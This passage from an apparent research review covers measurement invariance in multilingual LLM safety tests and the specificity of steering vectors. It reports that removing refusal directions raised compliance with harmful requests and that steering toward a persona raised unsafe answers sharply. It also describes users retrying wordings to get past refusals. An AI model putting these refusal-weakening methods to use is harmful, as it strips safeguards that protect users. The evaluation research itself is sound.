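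A language's own direction was not always the best. In Qwen3-8B, German captions produced the intended figure 7.8% of the time without steering, 20.2% with the German direction and 27.2% with directions from other languages. The diagonal of a transfer matrix is therefore a benchmark that other directions can exceed, and a ratio above 1 may only mean that the target language's own direction is poor.

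A language can also be a good source of steering directions without being a good target for them. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali directions raised figurative language in other languages by 18.9 points, but directions from other languages lowered it in Bengali by 0.6 points. This may be partly because the model rarely produces figurative Bengali. When Liu and colleagues just asked for it, Qwen3-8B succeeded 20.8% of the time and Ministral 61.1%, and Ministral also responded better to steering in Bengali.

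The choice of scale matters here too. Bengali's own direction raised Qwen3-8B's Bengali rate from 1.1% to 2.9%, and the English direction raised the English rate from 10.2% to 21.9%. The English gain is much larger in percentage points (11.7 versus 1.8), but the two gains are similar in log-odds (0.9 versus 1.0). Bengali's low starting rate can therefore explain why its own direction seemed weak, but not why the other languages' directions failed in Bengali.

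To look for a component shared across languages, Liu and colleagues averaged the directions from all languages except the target language. This average matched or beat the target language's own direction in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. They then took the part of the target language's own direction that was perpendicular to the average and scaled it up to the same length. It did worse than the complete direction in all 24 combinations. Much of the steering effect therefore comes from a component that the languages share, but this component may not represent figurative meaning, because the directions came from contrasts between figurative texts and image captions, which also differ in genre. Using literal texts from the same sources as the figurative ones reduced the genre difference, and the average gains remained positive.

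### Similar directions and similar effects

Researchers would need much less testing if they could predict transfer from the cosine similarity between directions. There is some evidence that they can within a model. Among the directions for harmful tool calls, Spanish and Portuguese were the most similar pair (0.83 to 0.95) and transferred best, while pairs involving English or Hindi were less similar (0.41 to 0.82) and transferred worst.

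Similarity between directions does not predict the size of their effects when comparing models. Ministral's directions were the most alike, with an average cosine of 0.90, but had the smallest effects. Cosine similarity does not measure steering strength or how the prompts respond to steering, and both affect the result.

A low cosine can also be misleading. In Ivanova's study, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of −0.01, at the layer where she measured them. Yet removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 97.7%, while removing Bashkir's own direction lowered it. The cosine was low at least partly because the Bashkir direction was a poor guide to refusal at that layer. A signal resembling the English direction appeared in Bashkir several layers later.

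Two directions can also look alike because of how researchers compute them. Oppong and colleagues compared literal translations of harmful prompts with versions that native speakers had adapted to local culture. Within each language, the two resulting directions had a cosine of at least 0.95. But both were computed by subtracting the same average over safe prompts, so anything unusual about those prompts affected both directions and made them more similar. Using a separate set of safe prompts for each version would show how much of the similarity remains.

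## What a passed or failed test allows one to conclude

If a refusal test passes every step, from the grouping of its prompts to their intercepts, the researcher can compare average levels across the tested wordings, as long as no shift affects every prompt alike. But passing doesn't establish what the prompts measure. θ stands for whatever the prompts have in common, and the equations hold equally well if that is caution, a general readiness to refuse or something else that varies between models.

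A refusal score could be invariant across languages and still reflect something other than refusal, for example model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factors extracted from benchmark scores often reflect model size instead of the ability they are named after. That evidence comes from tests of ability, but refusal scores could have the same problem. Checking how θ correlates with model size, and with refusals of harmless prompts, would help show what the score measures.

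Psychologists call this kind of check discriminant evidence. It shows that a measure or treatment is tied more closely to the construct it is named after than to related constructs.

### Steering vectors for rival ethical frameworks

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, looked for discriminant evidence in steering. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarian ethics, which judges an act by the welfare it produces. Each vector was the difference between a model's activations under an instruction to apply that framework and under a neutral instruction to give a decision with reasons. They steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on moral dilemmas, and another model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for each kind of reasoning.

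Researchers usually compare a steered model with an unsteered one, or with one steered by a random vector. The competing-target test compares the vector with its rival:

specificity = target score with the target's vector − target score with the rival's vector

If both vectors raise the Kantian score from 0.3 to 0.5, the Kantian vector's score is 0.2 higher than with no steering, but its specificity is zero. Xu and Sun averaged specificity over the two frameworks and treated the average as too small to be useful if its upper 95% bound was below 1/12, which is half a point on their six-point scale.

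In the main experiment, specificity was below that margin in every model, for all three ways of building the vectors and at both positive strengths. But naming a framework in the prompt moved the two scores apart by 0.75 to 1.

Two vectors that do almost nothing would also look interchangeable, and these were weak. On the test dilemmas, none raised its own framework's score enough to meet Xu and Sun's standard for a useful effect. The results at higher strengths are therefore more informative. Even at twice their natural length, the pairs produced at most about a sixth of the separation that prompting did. Two pairs reached the margin, both in the same model, but only because in each pair both vectors lowered the utilitarian score and the Kantian one lowered it more. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone passed the same test in all three models, with 25% to 40% of the effect of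 prompting, so the test can detect a specific vector.

The vectors' geometry suggests a reason. Any two vectors can be split into a shared part, half their sum, and a distinct part, half their difference. Here the distinct part made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90 between the two. The shared part resembled the effect of an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework. Most of the "Kantian" vector therefore had the effect of asking for ethical theory in general.

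The main experiment used only eight dilemmas, although the central result held on 24 more. Two models scored the answers and no people did, and the models' Kantian scores agreed only weakly.

A vector might have the same slope in every paraphrase and pass an invariance test, but an alternative vector might pass too, so the test may not distinguish them. For refusal, the directions that Joad and colleagues built from different kinds of declined prompts would make good alternatives to compare. Steering with a vector for refusing harmful requests should produce more refusals that cite harm than steering with a vector built from incomplete questions.

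### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a specific effect doesn't identify the direction that the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why with a linear approximation:

change in output ≈ αJv

The matrix J holds the sensitivity of each output score to each activation. If some direction v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then adding any multiple of v₀ to a steering vector v leaves its effect unchanged. Infinitely many vectors therefore produce the same behaviour.

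Researchers tested steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding random perpendicular directions to these vectors hardly changed the trait scores. The average standardised difference was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 threshold they used for a negligible difference. Vectors from a second method had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 with the originals, yet the standardised differences in behaviour were at most about 0.25.

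The vectors produced indistinguishable trait scores in these experiments, but that does not show that their outputs were the same. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular direction changed the scores for the next word 85% to 105% as much as steering itself had. In another test by Venkatesh and Kurapath, the standardised difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

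The matrix J also depends on the prompt, so a direction with no effect in one wording may have an effect in another. Testing more wordings can rule out some alternative vectors, but it can't show that only one remains. A researcher who finds the same steering effect in twenty paraphrases can say that the vector raises politeness scores in all of them, but needs other evidence to call it the model's politeness direction.

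### The same persona by prompt and by steering

A pass also applies only to the kind of condition tested. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models 25 personas, either through a system prompt or by steering, and measured how often the models answered harmful requests unsafely. With system prompts, the ranking of personas from safest to most dangerous was similar across four models, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. The results under steering were quite different, so the similar rankings do not show that some personas are simply safer than others. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers.

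| Model | Persona by system prompt | Persona by steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

When Llama was prompted to adopt a conscientious and agreeable persona, 3.8% of its answers were unsafe, which made the persona among the safest. When Llama was steered toward the same persona, 81.8% were unsafe, even though the researchers had matched how strongly the persona showed in answers to harmless prompts. A persona low in conscientiousness didn't show this reversal, with 41.4% unsafe answers under prompting and 29.5% under steering.

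Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In Llama, the vector for conscientiousness points partly away from the refusal direction, so steering towards it also weakens refusal. A competing-target test might have caught this, because it measures effects beyond the trait the vector is named after. The reversal also appeared in a reasoning model from DeepSeek, but not in Gemma or the larger Qwen model, where steering gave similar rates for every persona.

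### Remedies after a failure

If the test fails, the researcher can repair or drop prompts, let some of them differ, or make a narrower claim. This choice can affect the conclusion. Suppose ten prompts have equal discriminations, and after translation the log-odds of refusal stay the same for seven and fall by 2 for the other three. Caution then seems to have fallen by 0.6 if all ten prompts are averaged, but not to have changed if the three are dropped.

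Repairing a prompt works best when the researcher can identify the fault, as when translation turned the question about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up. The researcher corrects the translation and collects new answers. Dropping a prompt assumes that whatever made its results differ has nothing to do with caution. If the three prompts all concern drugs, and the model's safety training didn't cover drugs in that language, dropping them hides the weakness that the test should have found.

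Under **partial invariance**, which Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén proposed in 1989, researchers can keep the unusual items but let them have their own loadings or intercepts, using the remaining items as anchors. According to *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023), two items with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough to compare averages. In the example, freeing the three intercepts would give an estimate of no change in caution, the same answer as dropping the prompts.

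The comparison then depends entirely on the items that stay equal. If only two do, and translation made both easier to refuse, the model will look more cautious in that language than it is. With several languages, each pair may also rest on different prompts, so comparing English with Thai would measure something slightly different from comparing English with Swahili. Simulations have given mixed results on how well partial invariance works, as Leitgöb and colleagues report, but in a recent detailed one it was adequate under various conditions.

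Choosing which items to free is also difficult. Researchers often free one parameter at a time, guided by how much each change improves the fit. *What to do when scalar invariance fails* (2016) notes that such stepwise methods have been severely criticized, and that Byrne and colleagues themselves raised caveats. It considers the traditional approach unlikely to find the simplest explanation in large studies.

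Asparouhov and Muthén introduced a more automatic method, called alignment, in 2014. It starts from the configural model, in which every loading and intercept is free and the data can't determine the groups' averages. It then sets the averages so that as many loadings and intercepts as possible are equal across groups, with a few large exceptions. In the example, it would again give the solution with no change in caution and three unusual prompts.

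Alignment selects among solutions that fit equally well, so a good fit is no evidence that it selected the right one. It selects the simplest, even if the true explanation is more complicated. A review by Leitgöb and colleagues, who include both inventors of alignment, gives the rule of thumb that the method should work when fewer than 20% of the parameters differ. It can work when half of them differ, but not when every item shifts by its own random amount. Translated prompts may well shift in that way, since DIF was so common in the mathematics problems that Dhar and colleagues tested. The standard version of alignment also isn't designed for tests in which the same models answer every wording.

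When many items shift slightly in both directions, a Bayesian method called approximate invariance may work better. It gives the difference between two loadings or intercepts a prior centred on zero. A prior variance of 0.01, for example, puts 95% of the probability within about 0.2 of zero. The method assumes the differences are small and roughly cancel out. If a few are large, it pulls the estimates for those items towards the average and pushes the estimates for the other items away from their true values.

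The researcher can always narrow the claim by reporting each wording separately, for example "the model refused 59% of these 370 requests in these Chinese translations". This assumes the least about the items, but it still requires an accurate judge in each language. The result becomes misleading when a headline or a later paper restates it as a claim about the model's safety in Chinese.

### Does a valid comparison need invariance?

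Some researchers think these tests matter much less than psychologists believe. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, argue that much of the non-invariance in international surveys comes from the arithmetic of scales with fixed end points. If a country's average is near the end of the scale, its answers have little room to vary, so the items correlate differently there even if people understand them the same way. They also found that non-invariance did not affect how an index of values related to other variables.

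The arithmetic applies directly to refusal rates. For an item with discrimination a, the refusal rate rises by about

a × P(1 − P)

for each unit of θ, where P is the current rate. With a = 1.5, that is 0.375 at a rate of 50% but only 0.071 at 95%. A linear factor model would conclude that the loading had dropped by four fifths, although the item's curve was the same.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) make three replies to Welzel and colleagues in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*. First, they find too little theory behind Welzel and colleagues' choice to treat a score as an index defined by its items, like a cost-of-living index, rather than as the effect of an underlying trait. Second, they point out that factor models for ordered categories already exist, so researchers don't have to treat such answers as points on an unlimited scale. For refusal,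 the S-shaped curve serves the same purpose, except when rates are close to 100%. Third, they argue that using links with other variables to show that scores are comparable already assumes comparable scores.

*Evidence of Validity Does Not Rule Out Systematic Bias* uses simulations and survey data to argue that a score can have all the expected links with other variables and still be biased. For example, suppose small models answer Swahili requests with nonsense and large ones understand them. Refusals in Swahili will then rise with model size, as one might expect of a safety score, even if the larger models are no more cautious. The paper agrees that applying factor models to unsuitable data can mislead. In a reply, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel and colleagues maintain that standard tests can't distinguish the artefact from real differences in meaning when averages differ widely.

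Another, more basic objection to requiring invariance is that the average over a fixed set of prompts is well defined even if the prompts shift by different amounts, just as a drug trial can report an average effect when patients respond differently. On this view, partial invariance and alignment define the difference between two languages so that unusual prompts count for little or nothing, rather than uncovering the true difference. In the example with ten prompts, both −0.6, the average difference over all ten, and 0, the difference when unusual prompts are discounted, are correct.

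Using simple average scores instead of factor scores sometimes makes little practical difference. Bratt, in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, compared the two for trust in surveys of 546,954 people in 39 countries and found the country results practically indistinguishable. This is reassuring about the scoring method but less so about bias, because both scores use the same answers and would both change if a shift affected every item in one country.

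### The risk to a user and the reason for it

For refusal, each side of this dispute is right about a different question. If a Swahili speaker can get harmful help that an English speaker can't, the risk is real whether the model is less cautious in Swahili or the test items work differently in that language. Someone deciding whether to release a model in Kenya needs the rate of harmful answers in Swahili, and correcting that rate for differential item functioning (DIF) would hide part of the danger.

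Someone who wants to explain or fix the gap needs to know how widespread it is. If the model is less cautious in Swahili in general, broader safety training may help. If a few kinds of request account for the gap, a developer can train on those. Invariance tests help to distinguish these cases.

Answering the first question still requires prompts that resemble requests Swahili speakers would actually make, which mistranslated prompts may not. The relevant rate also depends on the user. An average over common phrasings is a sensible measure for ordinary users, but a determined user can try one wording after another, so the share of requests that succeed in at least one wording is more relevant. That share can be higher than the rate for any single wording, as it was in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

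### Treating wordings as a sample

Researchers can also treat the wordings as a sample from all the ways of making a request, instead of asking whether two wordings are equivalent. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, does this by dividing the variation in scores among its sources, such as models, prompts, wordings and their combinations. The table gives invented refusal rates for two models that answered the same prompts in four wordings.

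| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 64% | 58% | 68% | 65% | 5.3 points |
| Model B | 60% | 55% | 47% | 58% | 55% | 5.7 points |
| Difference | 10 points | 9 points | 11 points | 10 points | 10 points | 0.8 points |

Model A refuses 65% of the time on average across the four wordings. If the wordings are a random sample and their effects roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the average over all possible wordings runs from 57% to 73%. For a single new wording, the interval runs from 46% to 84%, so the four wordings only roughly predict the refusal rate on another.

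The difference between the models' refusal rates varies far less across wordings than either rate does. Changing the wording moves both rates in the same direction, so most of its effect cancels out. The interval for the difference in a new wording is 7 to 13 points. A paper could reasonably report that A refuses more often than B across phrasings while giving only a wide range for each rate. The same method works for steering, using the slope in each wording instead of the refusal rate.

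A fuller version also lets each item's intercept and loading vary randomly between groups and estimates how much they vary. Leitgöb and colleagues cite rough minimums of 30 or 50 groups for models of this general kind. A study could write enough paraphrases to meet that minimum, but most language studies include too few languages.

The main weakness is treating the tested phrasings and languages as a random sample. Nobody has a list of all possible phrasings to draw from. Paraphrases from a language model reflect what that model tends to write, and users may write differently. The assumption suits languages even less, because a researcher who tests Thai and Swahili usually wants to know about those two languages, not about an average language. It makes more sense to report each language separately and treat the phrasings within it as the sample. An average can also hide a dangerous exception,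 so it is worth reporting the result for the worst wording separately.

### From test result to claim

The table lists what one can conclude from each result, assuming the judge is accurate and there are enough independent models to detect differences that matter. A non-significant result from a few models doesn't count as a pass.

| Result | Permitted claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
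| No invariance test, or prompts that group differently | Observed rates for these prompts in each wording | Any comparison of underlying caution |
| Same grouping of prompts | The prompts have a similar structure in each wording | Differences in the size of effects or in average caution |
| Equal loadings | Comparisons of how caution varies with other things, such as model size, if those things affect answers only through caution | Which wording has the higher average caution |
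| Equal loadings and intercepts | Comparisons of average caution, if no shift affects every prompt | That the score measures caution and not something related |
| Partial invariance or a good alignment | Comparisons of average caution, if the items treated as equal really are | The same comparison for the prompts that differ |
| Same steering slope in every wording | The vector changes the measured behaviour equally in these wordings | That the vector acts through the concept in its name |
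| Slopes with the same sign but different sizes | The direction of the effect | The size of the effect in a new wording |
| Slopes that reverse for some inputs | The average effect on this set, with the share of reversals | That steering works on any given input |
| Larger effect on the target than a rival vector has | The effect is specific compared with that rival | That the model itself uses this direction |

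The share of reversals can mislead when each prompt has only one sampled answer with steering and one without. Suppose steering raises every prompt's chance of refusal from 50% to 60%. On about 20% of prompts (0.5 × 0.4), the model will happen to refuse without steering and comply when steered, so these prompts will look anti-steerable although none are. Using log-probabilities or sampling many answers per prompt avoids this.

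### What to report

1. The claim, stated as either a rate of behaviour or a level of an underlying construct.
2. The number of models and model families, and the number of prompts, wordings and answers per prompt.
3. The source of each wording, and how people checked that it asks for the same thing.
4. The judge's error rates in each wording, with refusals, harmful answers and other answers counted separately.
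5. The rates before and after steering in every wording.
6. The scale of each comparison, such as percentage points or log-odds, and whether the conclusion changes on another scale.
7. The share of inputs on which steering reverses the behaviour, measured from the unsteered answer, together with the average slope and an estimate of how many reversals chance would produce.
8. Which invariance tests the score passed or failed, with the size and uncertainty of the differences as well as the verdict.
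9. The anchors, and every prompt that the researchers repaired, dropped or allowed to differ, with results both before and after the change.
10. The spread across wordings and the result for the worst one.
11. For steering, the effect of at least one vector built in the same way for a rival target.
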